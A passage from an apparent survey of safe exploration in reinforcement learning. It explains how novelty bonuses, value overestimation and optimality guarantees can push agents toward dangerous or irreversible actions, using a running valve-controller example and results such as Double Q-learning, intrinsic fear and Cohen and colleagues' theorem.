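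*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets RND as a simple form of optimistic value learning, in which the agent learns to predict how much novelty lies ahead. Unlike an upper confidence bound, which estimates how good an action might be, the RND bonus is computed without reference to good or bad outcomes.

### "Dancing with skulls"

RND agents earned large bonuses at dangerous moments. Burda and colleagues plotted the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge and matched many of its spikes to events on the screen. Eight spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life, compared with three when it passed a difficult obstacle and two when it picked up an object. The largest spike came at the end, when the agent reached a torch for the first time. They chose this episode as an illustration, so the proportions may not be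 typical.

They also noticed a habit they called "dancing with skulls". Once an agent was collecting all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in another game, Pitfall!, behaved similarly.

The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that dangerous states may keep their bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This explanation is plausible. An agent that dies soon after entering a dangerous place collects only a few screens there, so the predictor has little data to train on and the bonus falls slowly. The agent can stand on a safe platform indefinitely, so the bonus there soon vanishes. If this is right, a novelty bonus favors danger even though its formula does not refer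 to danger.

The training setup also reduced the penalty for dying. When a game ended, the agent's future game rewards were cut off as usual, but its future bonuses carried on into the next game. Burda and colleagues designed it this way on purpose. They imagine a player, Alice, attempting a tricky jump toward what may be a secret room. If a game over reduced all her future returns to zero, she might become "overly risk averse", even though she would lose only the time it takes to play back to the same point. In tests without any game rewards, agents whose bonuses continued after death found more rooms, up to 21 in one run.

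This reasoning is sound for a video game. It also shows how much an exploring agent's caution can depend on whether its bonuses continue after death. Suppose that after dying, an agent needs 100 familiar steps to return to the edge of what it knows. If bonuses stop at death, it loses all future bonuses. If they continue, the delay reduces their value to 37 percent of what it was with a discount factor of 0.99 (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), or to 90 percent with a discount factor of 0.999.

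### Why curious agents avoided dying

The large-scale curiosity study seems to point the other way. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, on prediction-error bonuses alone. The agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended, so death was just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

The agents learned to avoid dying because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life replaces a complicated pattern of broken bricks with the same full wall. An agent rewarded for novelty has to stay alive, and in doing so it scores points. With the better of the two main versions of the bonus, agents outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games.

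The two findings are compatible. Dying returns the agent to familiar screens, so it loses future bonuses, but it earns large bonuses for the screens just before death because they are rare. An agent under both influences would stay close to danger without dying, which is consistent with dancing with skulls.

The protection against death depends on resets in two ways. First, what follows death has to be familiar. A wrecked plant does not return to its normal starting condition, and its sensors give readings that the controller has never seen. Those readings earn bonuses for as long as the controller keeps running. Second, the agent has to learn by dying that death leads to nothing new. In both studies, the agent trained on many copies of a game at once and could lose as many lives as it needed to in each. An agent facing a fatal action for the first time has no such experience, and in a plant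 without resets, a single death comes too late to teach it anything.

Ending the bonuses when the plant is destroyed would remove the reward for wreckage, but to avoid opening the valve to C, the agent would still have to predict that doing so destroys the plant.

### When a bonus outweighs a known penalty

A bonus can also make an agent repeat an action it already knows is harmful. Suppose a third valve setting, D, does minor damage that engineers can repair, and the controller has correctly learned to count the damage as a penalty of 1. The bonus for the n-th use of D is 5/√n, and the bonus for familiar settings has shrunk to almost nothing. All else being equal, the controller gains by using D as long as 5/√n is greater than 1. The bonus falls from 5 on the first use to 2.5 on the fourth and 1 on the 25th, so the controller damages the plant about 25 times.

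With a bonus of β/√n and a penalty of P, the agent takes the action about (β/P)² times. Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples the accidents, to 100. A bonus of 5/n would fall to 1 by the fifth use. With β = 0.2, the best-performing value in one comparison in *#Exploration*, the penalty would outweigh the bonus from the start.

Designers therefore need to know the size of the bonus relative to the penalties, and there is no standard ratio. The RND study weighted game rewards twice as heavily as bonuses, while the curiosity study, in the experiments that combined the two, weighted game rewards 100 times as heavily. The RND study also clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1, which is common in Atari research. If an engineer copied that setting and set the penalty for a wreck at −10,000, clipping would reduce it to −1.

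*CDE* (2025), a method for training language models, caps the bonus so it can never turn a negative reward into a positive one. The same cap would stop the controller from gaining from its repeated use of D. It would not prevent a first use of C, because C produces no negative reward until it has been used.

### Bonuses that take danger into account

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tried to make curious agents more careful. They put agents in a grid world with fatal lava and slippery ice. An agent with a bonus for information discovered the most states but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn its random behavior and slid into the lava. They then tried a bonus for empowerment, the amount of control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. An agent with only this bonus never died, but it stayed where it started. An agent with the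 sum of the two bonuses explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than one with the information bonus alone.

The improvement was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own representation of the grid from images. Deaths also did not fall to zero, and a new episode began after each one. Empowerment makes an agent avoid places it cannot control once it has recognized them, and in this experiment the agent could learn to recognize some of them by dying there.

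*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns the pseudo-count into a penalty. The agent stores the unsafe states it has visited and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory. The closer the match, the higher the penalty. In eight simulated navigation and running tasks, this agent broke its safety limits much less often than agents trained by existing methods, while earning similar rewards. But the memory holds only unsafe states the agent has already visited, so it starts empty. For uses such as driving, where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

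The obvious alternative to rewarding novelty is to penalize it. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) includes a small test of this in a simulated racing task, using the RND score as the warning signal. The score stayed small throughout training and had little effect on the agent, and every run ended over its safety budget. The test was not a controlled comparison, but the result is unsurprising because a racing agent soon becomes familiar with the places where it crashes, even though they remain dangerous.

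*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a driving agent that treats novelty and danger separately. SAGE uses learned models to predict the chance of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that prediction, and combines them into a score called "fear". If fear exceeds a threshold, an expert driver or a fallback program takes over. Prediction error lowers this threshold rather than earning a bonus, so the agent gives up control sooner in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, if the threshold were 0.3 on an unfamiliar road and 0.6 on a familiar one, a fear score of 0.4 would trigger a takeover only on the unfamiliar road. In simulated driving and tests with a small mobile robot, SAGE reduced safety violations while performing its tasks about as well as strong existing methods.

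This reverses the usual effect of novelty, but it may not be enough to prevent a first fatal action. The agent can measure its prediction error only after it has acted, so the threshold comes one step too late for a danger that gives no warning. The fear score is predictive, but Hu and colleagues calculate its uncertainty term by averaging the spread that each model predicts, which mainly measures the predicted randomness of the outcome. Several models trained without data from setting C could all predict a safe result with little spread, and the fear score would stay low. Disagreement between the models' predictions, which Shyam and colleagues use to attract an agent to the unknown, would be a better warning.

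## Overestimated values that nobody intended

Untested actions can attract an agent even if its designers use no high starting values, confidence bounds or novelty bonuses. Suppose the valve controller estimates the value of every setting as accurately as it can and picks the setting with the highest estimate. The highest of several imperfect estimates tends to be too high, and the estimates for untested settings are usually the least accurate.

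### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose the controller knows that setting A is worth 60. The valve also has 20 untested settings, each worth 0 because it would wreck the plant. The controller's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30.

An untested setting looks better than A only if it has an upward error of more than two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3 percent. But the controller compares all 20 settings, and the chance that at least one looks better than A is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37 percent. With 200 untested settings, it is about 99 percent.

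| Untested settings | Highest estimate, on average | Chance that at least one looks better than A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 56 | 37% |
| 200 | 82 | 99% |

Each estimate here is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces an error because it favors settings with large upward errors. Researchers call this maximization bias. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) relates it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win and overpay.

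The example overstates the danger by treating the errors as independent, which they rarely are in a real network. If all the estimates shared the same error, the chance would stay at 2.3 percent however many settings there were. The example also understates the danger by centering the estimates on the true value of 0. When a controller has no data on a setting, its estimates need not be centered there. If it generalized from A and centered its guesses on 60, each untested setting would have an even chance of looking better than A, and with 20 independent guesses at least one almost certainly would.

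### Thrun and Schwartz's result

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large the bias is in Q-learning. Each update moves an estimate toward a target that includes γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the next state has m actions with the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. On average, m random points divide this interval into m + 1 equal gaps of 2ε/(m + 1). The highest estimate lies one gap below the top, at ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), so the target is too high by an average of

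γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With five equally good actions, errors of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.99, the average overestimate, or bias, is 6.6. This is the largest bias possible for that error range and number of actions. There is no bias if one action is so much better that its error range doesn't overlap with the others. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its maximum in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and smaller in board games, where few moves are good.

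Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that estimation errors can cause overestimation even if they aren't uniform or independent. If m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Overestimation can also occur without randomness. In a demonstration with ten equally good actions, they fitted a polynomial to exact values of each action, leaving out different points for each one. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the points it was given, but it was less accurate between them, and the overestimation got worse.

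### How the error spreads

Q-learning bootstraps, learning each estimate partly from other estimates, so an overestimate in one state enters the targets for every state that leads to it. If every update added an error of 6.6 and nothing corrected it, the total error would approach 6.6/(1 − 0.99) = 660, even though no setting can be worth more than 100.

Thrun and Schwartz saw this happen with a simulated robot that had to steer around an obstacle to a goal worth 1. In one version, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1. Much smaller errors can also ruin a policy. Discounting makes the values of neighboring states nearly equal on a long route, so a slight overestimate can reverse their order. They calculated that an agent with five actions can be expected to learn a 60-step route only if its errors stay below 0.0094.

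Overestimation can change how actions rank only if it inflates some values more than others, and the values of safe actions often aren't inflated. Van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and the option of walking away, which ended the game and was worth exactly 0. Nearly every bet had an expected loss of 5.3 cents. After 100,000 trials of each action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the step size reduced this only to about $9.60. Each bet returned the player to the table, so its update target used the highest of the 171 value estimates, and an overestimate for one bet could inflate the values of the others. Walking away led to no further choices, so its value stayed correct.

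The same thing happens in large neural networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns Atari games from the screen, and found that it overestimated its values in all 49 games they tested. It still played Pong perfectly, but its scores in Asterix and Wizard of Wor fell as its estimates rose sharply.

### Guesses about actions outside the data

A neural network gives a value for every action, including actions missing from its data. *For SALE* (2023) calls the output for such an action "effectively a guess". Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. The guesses can be too low or too high, but an agent that chooses the action with the highest value favors the ones that are too high.

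These guesses often favor extreme actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compares the actions in recorded data with the actions that a trained network values most. The recorded actions averaged about 60 to 80 percent of the maximum size. The actions the network valued most were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, where there were no data to correct overestimates. Similarly, if a valve controller's data cover only settings between 30 and 60 percent open, and output rises over that range, the controller could assign the highest value to opening the valve all the way.

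Bootstrapping can make the guesses worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a loop that arises because networks are smooth. When training raises the value of a recorded action, it also raises the values of similar actions that are not in the data. If one of those values becomes the highest in its state, it is used in the next target, which raises the value of the recorded action again.

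Fujimoto and colleagues showed that an agent can learn much worse when it can't try the actions it overestimates. They trained two agents at the same time on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only the first agent controlled the robot. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. When the first agent overestimated an action, it could try the action and see the result, which the second agent couldn't do.

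A third agent learned from a million steps of expert control. It soon preferred actions that the expert did not take, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. The expert's data did not prevent this because they contained no examples of the bad actions.

### What it takes to correct the error

When an agent acts while it learns, trying an action usually corrects an overestimate of its value. But the valve controller wrecks the plant when it tries an overestimated setting. With 200 untested settings, an average of 4.6 look better than A. If the plant resets after each wreck and one trial is enough to correct an estimate, the controller causes an average of 4.6 wrecks before it settles on A.

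A controller that learns only from recorded data may still overestimate untested actions when its training ends, and its first chance to correct the error comes when it is running the plant. Methods such as conservative Q-learning therefore lower the values of untested actions during training.

An agent that can try actions may still make errors faster than its trials correct them. *For SALE* reports extrapolation error in agents that were still collecting data, after a change expanded the description of an action from 8 numbers to 256 in one task. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from recorded data, treats overestimates as harmless for exploration, which assumes that the trials themselves do no damage. But it also notes that overestimates can make a network's parameters grow until the network loses its ability to learn.

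### How overestimation differs from optimism

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that extrapolation error may act as a kind of accidental optimism, since it leads an agent to explore what it doesn't know. But an accidental overestimate lacks two properties of an upper confidence bound, which narrows at a known rate and lies above the true value with a probability that the designers choose.

Overestimation can persist even for actions the agent has tried many times. In the roulette experiment, a starting value of 0 was already optimistic, because no bet was worth more than 0. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimates were far higher than at the start, although almost no uncertainty would have remained for an optimistic method to reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty".

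Overestimation also does not ensure that an agent explores what is worth exploring. A network may underestimate the value of a good untested action, and the agent may then never try it. The proofs for R-MAX and UCRL2 depend on scores that, with high probability, are never too low, so they do not apply to such an agent. The agent still faces the risks of optimism, but it has no guarantee of eventually finding the best policy.

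Unintended overestimation is also harder to turn off than a novelty bonus. Designers can set the bonus to zero, but no line of the program adds the overestimation. An engineer reading the log would see the controller choose the setting with the highest estimated value, as intended.

### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of value estimates and trains them on separate experience. To update the first set, the agent finds the next state's action with the highest value in that set, but uses the second set's value for that action in the target. An error that made the action look good in the first set is unlikely to recur in the second. In the roulette experiment, the estimates approached the true values much faster than with Q-learning.

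The method can underestimate values instead. Suppose a state has one action worth 60 and another worth 0, and the first set picks the wrong one 10 percent of the time. An unbiased second set then gives an average of 0.9 × 60 = 54, which is less than the 60 the agent could get by choosing correctly.

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to DQN in an agent called Double DQN. DQN already kept an older copy of its network for computing targets, so they had the current network choose the action and the older copy estimate its value. On 49 Atari games, this raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 percent of a human tester's.

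Because the older copy is so similar to the current network, the two share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games, all but Montezuma's Revenge. Their own agent learns two sets of estimates that share most of one network but are trained on different samples of the agent's experience. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47, and its overall score was 31 percent higher.

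With two entirely separate networks, the estimates often became too low, and the gain in score shrank to 23 percent. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and hurt performance badly. Sharing helped the agents learn, but it also gave the two sets of estimates more errors in common. A designer who tunes such an agent for its score may therefore keep some overestimation, which is reasonable when the agent can restart the game.

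These methods mainly correct the values used to compute other estimates. The agent still chooses the action with the highest score. Van Hasselt's agents and those of Nagarajan and colleagues score each action by averaging their two estimates. A more cautious rule is to use the lower estimate. The table shows how each rule would change the valve example if the second estimate had errors of the same size as the first, and independent of them.

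| Score for each setting | Some setting looks better than A, out of 20 | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 37% | 99% |
| Average of two estimates | 4.6% | 37% |
| Lower of two estimates | 1.0% | 9.8% |

The improvement depends on the two networks' guesses being independent. Networks of the same design, trained on the same data, may make similar guesses about a setting that neither has seen. If their guesses were identical, the chances would remain at 37 and 99 percent.

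### The lower of several estimates

Many robot controllers use actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their values. Training pushes the actor toward actions to which the critic assigns high values, including actions whose values it overestimates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced a correction called clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to compute the target that both are trained to match. This correction became the default in most advanced actor-critic methods, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021).

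Taking the lower value is a mild form of pessimism. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that the lower of two estimates equals their average minus one standard deviation, so the score falls furthest where the critics disagree most. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 30, the lower value is on average 17 below the truth. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 1.7 below. This favors well-tested actions over untested ones, provided that the critics disagree more about the untested ones.

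Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended the idea to any number of estimates and calculated the bias under Thrun and Schwartz's assumptions. With eight equally good actions, their formula gives an upward bias of 0.78γε for one estimate, 0.40γε for two and 0.13γε for three, but a slight downward bias of 0.06γε for four. The downward bias approaches γε as the number of estimates grows.

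Overcorrection can help or hurt, depending on what the uncertain actions lead to. Lan and colleagues built a small test in which an agent could either stop with a reward of 0 or go on to a state with eight actions, all with random rewards. When these rewards averaged slightly below 0, double Q-learning found the best policy fastest. When they averaged slightly above 0, plain Q-learning was fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. *MinMaxMin Q-learning* (2024) similarly argues that an agent that relies only on the lower estimate explores poorly and collects worse data.

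In Lan and colleagues' test, a mistake in either direction did little harm. In the valve plant, an estimate that is too low can make the controller miss out on up to 30 if C is good, while one that is too high can lead to the plant's destruction. Because these losses are so unequal, a method that errs equally in both directions is not neutral.

Designers cannot always make their estimates unbiased. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, cite statistical work showing that for various distributions, no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists. Their own method averages the estimates of all actions that are not significantly worse than the apparent best. A stricter significance test shifts the bias down, and a looser one shifts it up. They also mention a proposal to separate estimation from exploration by first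 making the values as accurate as possible, then adding exploration deliberately. That would suit dangerous settings better, because designers could at least decide how much the agent explores.

Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested a more direct remedy in 1993. A designer could bias the agent toward low predictions where data are sparse, for instance by training it on invented examples with low values.

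### Agents that forget disasters

A trial corrects an estimate only for as long as the agent retains the result. A controller that stores values in a table keeps a penalty of −1,000 for setting C until it tries C again, but a neural network can lose that penalty. DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of its most recent experience, which held a million steps in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. The record of a wreck is dropped from such a buffer a million steps later. The training data then no longer include the outcome of C, and the network's estimate for C can drift upward again as it learns about other situations.

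*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) points out that a larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty is lost when the disaster drops out of the replay buffer. Keeping all past experience isn't enough either, because disasters make up a smaller share of the training data as the agent gets better at avoiding them.

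The problem appears in a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1, and earns more reward the higher it stands. Each turn it moves left or right by 0.01, plus some random noise, and it dies if it goes past either end. A good policy is to go right when low and left when close to the top. DQN learned such a policy quickly, but with further training it switched to always moving right and fell off. It had learned from most of the slope that higher was better, and once it had forgotten the falls, it applied the same rule at the edge.

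Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the chance of a disaster within the next few steps. After each disaster, the agent adds the states leading up to it to a permanent list of dangerous states. The fear radius sets how many steps back the agent goes. The second network trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so dangerous states never become rare in its training data. The agent multiplies the predicted chance of disaster by a number called the fear factor and subtracts the result from its Q-learning targets.

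In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius gave mixed results. In the bad runs, the predicted danger rose above zero only in the last five moves before a fall, too late to recover. A radius of 20 worked much better. Simply replaying the disasters more often did not improve on ordinary DQN.

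The reward lost by using the method also has a theoretical limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a perfect fear network reduces the average reward per step by at most the fear factor times the share of time that the best policy spends in dangerous states. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a share of 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005.

Results on three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, varied more. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, ordinary DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the agents with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often as ordinary DQN. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents learned to give up lives for points, which a fixed penalty allows if the points are worth more than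 the penalty.

The list of dangerous states starts empty, like Gao and colleagues' memory of unsafe states, so it cannot prevent the first disaster. Intrinsic fear also needs danger to build up over several steps, because the second network judges states rather than actions. If opening the valve to C wrecks the plant at once, the states just before the wreck are those of ordinary running at setting A. The agent would add these to its list and learn to fear normal operation, without learning that C was the cause.

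## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent with intrinsic fear learns from disasters it has already survived. Most proofs that exploration is efficient similarly assume that the agent can carry on after any mistake. Without this assumption, no learning rule can guarantee low regret in every environment, and one of the strongest guarantees proved for exploring agents implies that an agent satisfying it will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to destroy itself.

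### Where the proofs need a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They observe that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practice, and that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them usefully.

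Work on regret usually calls these environments "communicating" and often reserves "ergodic" for the stronger property that the agent's starting point soon stops affecting which states it visits. According to *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025), many regret proofs assume this stronger property, which is hard to verify or justify in practice. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) instead uses the word to mean that the average reward over many runs equals the average over time in a single run.

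An environment is communicating if its diameter is finite. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) works with a slightly larger class, the weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does, like the running-in period of a new machine. In both classes, the best long-run average reward is the same wherever the agent starts, so no mistake can lower it permanently. The valve plant belongs to neither class if setting C wrecks it for good. The controller cannot get from the wreck back to a running plant, and it never has to leave the running plant, because it can keep the valve at A forever.

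The regret bound that Jaksch and colleagues proved for UCRL2 depends on the agent always having a way back. If one state looks better than another in the agent's optimistic model, an agent in the worse state can reach the better one in at most D steps on average, where D is the diameter, and it gives up a reward of at most 1 per step on the way. The values of the two states can therefore differ by at most D. This limits how much reward the agent can lose through any error in the model, and the proof adds up these losses. If the agent is wrecked and nobody can repair it, it keeps losing reward and the total has no limit.

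Jaksch and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the regret of any learning algorithm grows at least in proportion to √(D · S · A · T), for S states, A actions and T steps. Slow recovery therefore raises the minimum worst-case regret for every method, including those that aren't optimistic.

### The two doors

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives a simple example of a mistake that cannot be undone. The agent's first action is like a choice between two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door leads to 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in until it has gone through a door, and then it cannot come back.

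An agent that always goes left loses everything in the second version. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected regret after T steps is (1 − p)T in the first version and pT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. That regret grows in proportion to time, and nothing the agent learns later can reduce it.

Neither optimism nor pessimism helps the agent choose between the doors. With a discount factor of 0.99, an optimist scores both at about 100 and a pessimist scores both at 0. In Plaut and colleagues' general description of the dilemma, the agent cannot neglect an unexplored action because it could lead to paradise, but cannot risk it because it could lead to disaster. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses an example with the same structure, one starting state and two final ones, to explain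 why researchers have rarely studied learning without some communicating assumption.

The valve controller is in a better position because it can avoid the unknown state C by staying at A. Suppose it opens the valve to C at the first step with probability p and otherwise stays at A forever. Its discounted regret is 30(1 − p) if C is good and 60p if C is ruinous. The worst-case regret is lowest at p = 1/3, where both equal 20. A designer minimizing worst-case regret would therefore build a controller with a one-in-three chance of opening the valve. If the designer scores a wreck at −1,000, the probability falls to about 2.8 percent, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

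Theorists avoid the two-door problem by adding assumptions, which Plaut and colleagues sort into three groups. The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from every error. Some work instead gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of the actions that cause catastrophe, and in a few papers the agent can ask a mentor. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses prior knowledge. Its methods can learn in environments with traps, but they require advance information about which states the agent can reach from each state under each action. For the valve, that would include whether C can lead to a wreck.

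### Optimism about states that do not exist

An optimistic agent's regret can grow in proportion to time even if it never enters a trap. This happens when UCRL2 keeps pursuing states it cannot reach, such as an impossible wall configuration in Breakout.

Fruit and colleagues also tested this on a standard problem in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. The program lists 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them cannot arise from any starting position. With all 500 listed, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while the researchers' own algorithm, TUCRL, learned the task. When they removed those 100 combinations, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

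TUCRL cannot permanently rule out reaching a never-visited state, because a transition to it may exist but be rare. The number of failed tries it requires before ruling out a transition rises slowly over time, so it periodically explores again. In a test with three states, its regret jumped each time it did so, at longer and longer intervals.

Fruit and colleagues proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In their example, one action earns an average of 0.5 per step. A second action has an unknown probability ε, possibly 0, of leading to a state where the agent can average 1 per step. After a million failures, the agent still can't tell whether the second action never works or works once in ten million tries. No algorithm can both find the better state reasonably fast whenever it is reachable and keep its regret logarithmic when it is not.

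None of this deals with traps. Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite environment without prior knowledge, but their guarantee assumes that the agent starts in a communicating part of the environment, meaning that it can get back to the start from any state it can reach. They call this assumption fairly common in practice because every task with resets satisfies it. The valve plant violates it because the controller can reach the wreck and cannot return.

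### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, another well-known method, explores without inflating any value. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. It draws one at random from that distribution, acts for a while as if it were the real one, updates the distribution with what it observed, and draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studied a version that keeps each draw long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, 99 percent of that reward falls within the first 459 steps.

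Suppose the valve controller gives C a 10 percent chance of being good. At each draw, it then has a 10 percent chance of picking a world in which C is good and opening the valve. Running the plant at A provides no evidence about C, so the chance stays at 10 percent. After 44 draws, or about 20,000 steps, there is a 99 percent chance that the controller has opened the valve. If it had started with a chance of 1 percent, it would still have opened the valve eventually, but later.

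Thompson sampling accounts for how likely a disaster is, which an upper confidence bound does only loosely, but like an optimistic agent, it doesn't account for how severe the disaster would be. The controller opens the valve in every sampled world where C is good and stays at A in every one where C is bad, whether the designers score a wreck at 0 or at −10,000.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling eventually acts almost as well as any agent could from its present position. The expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment to which the agent initially gave a positive probability. But they could show that regret measured from the start grows more slowly than time only for recoverable environments. An environment is recoverable if an agent that has followed the worst possible policy until step t can switch to the best one with a loss that shrinks to zero as t grows.

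A permanently wrecked plant is not recoverable, and with a fixed discount factor, a plant that engineers can rebuild in 1,000 steps is not recoverable either. At the moment of the wreck, the output after the repair is worth 60 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.003, so a controller with this discount factor has almost no reason to prefer a long outage to a permanent one.

Leike and colleagues advise taking their own guarantee "with a grain of salt". It gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and an agent that meets it has to explore every trap in case one contains "hidden treasure".

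### "Curiosity killed the cat"

Cohen and colleagues formalized this warning as a theorem. Its first premise is that the agent may have to face any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including those with traps, those without resets, and those whose rules change on a fixed date.

The second premise is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, a standard defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). In each of these environments, the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its present position must shrink to zero with probability 1. A weaker version requires this only of the average gap over time. For years nobody knew whether any agent could meet the strong standard in all of these environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructed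 one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its chance of exploring falls toward zero.

An agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if an agent explores with probability 1/t at each step t, starting at step 2, the chance that it has not explored by the end of step t is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (t − 1)/t = 1/t, which falls to zero as t grows. If a single exploratory move is fatal, the agent's chance of surviving indefinitely is zero, even though its chance of exploring at step 1,000 is only 1 in 1,000.

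The third premise, "No Heaven", is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum in the real environment. The maximum on the valve's scale is 100, and the plant satisfies the premise because even a good C is worth only 90. The agent may receive the full reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it almost continuously.

From these premises, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent has to try everything. Suppose C wrecks the plant only occasionally, and the controller has tried it three times, survived, and never tries it again. Suppose also that a second world is identical to the real one, except that a fourth try brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The controller never makes a fourth try, so it receives the same observations in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, a value of about 100 is available whenever the plant is running, but the controller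 keeps getting less, and the gap never closes. A program can calculate the second world's probabilities, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must do well there too. The controller must therefore make a fourth try and, by the same argument, a fifth, and so on without end. The argument also works for plans of many steps, as long as the situation in which they start keeps recurring.

Suppose a plan has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero. The agent keeps trying the plan whenever it can, so it will be destroyed unless the opportunity stops arising. In general, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent's chance of causing it shrinks toward zero in any situation that keeps recurring. For agents that meet only the weaker standard, either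 the event happens or opportunities to cause it stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second possibility incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot that could not cause its own destruction would have lost much of its normal ability, though they grant that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The proof does not depend on this interpretation. If engineers bolted the valve so that it could not reach C, a wreck by that route would become inaccessible, and the controller could still run the plant perfectly well. But they would have to block every route to destruction, which is far harder for an agent that acts in the wider world.

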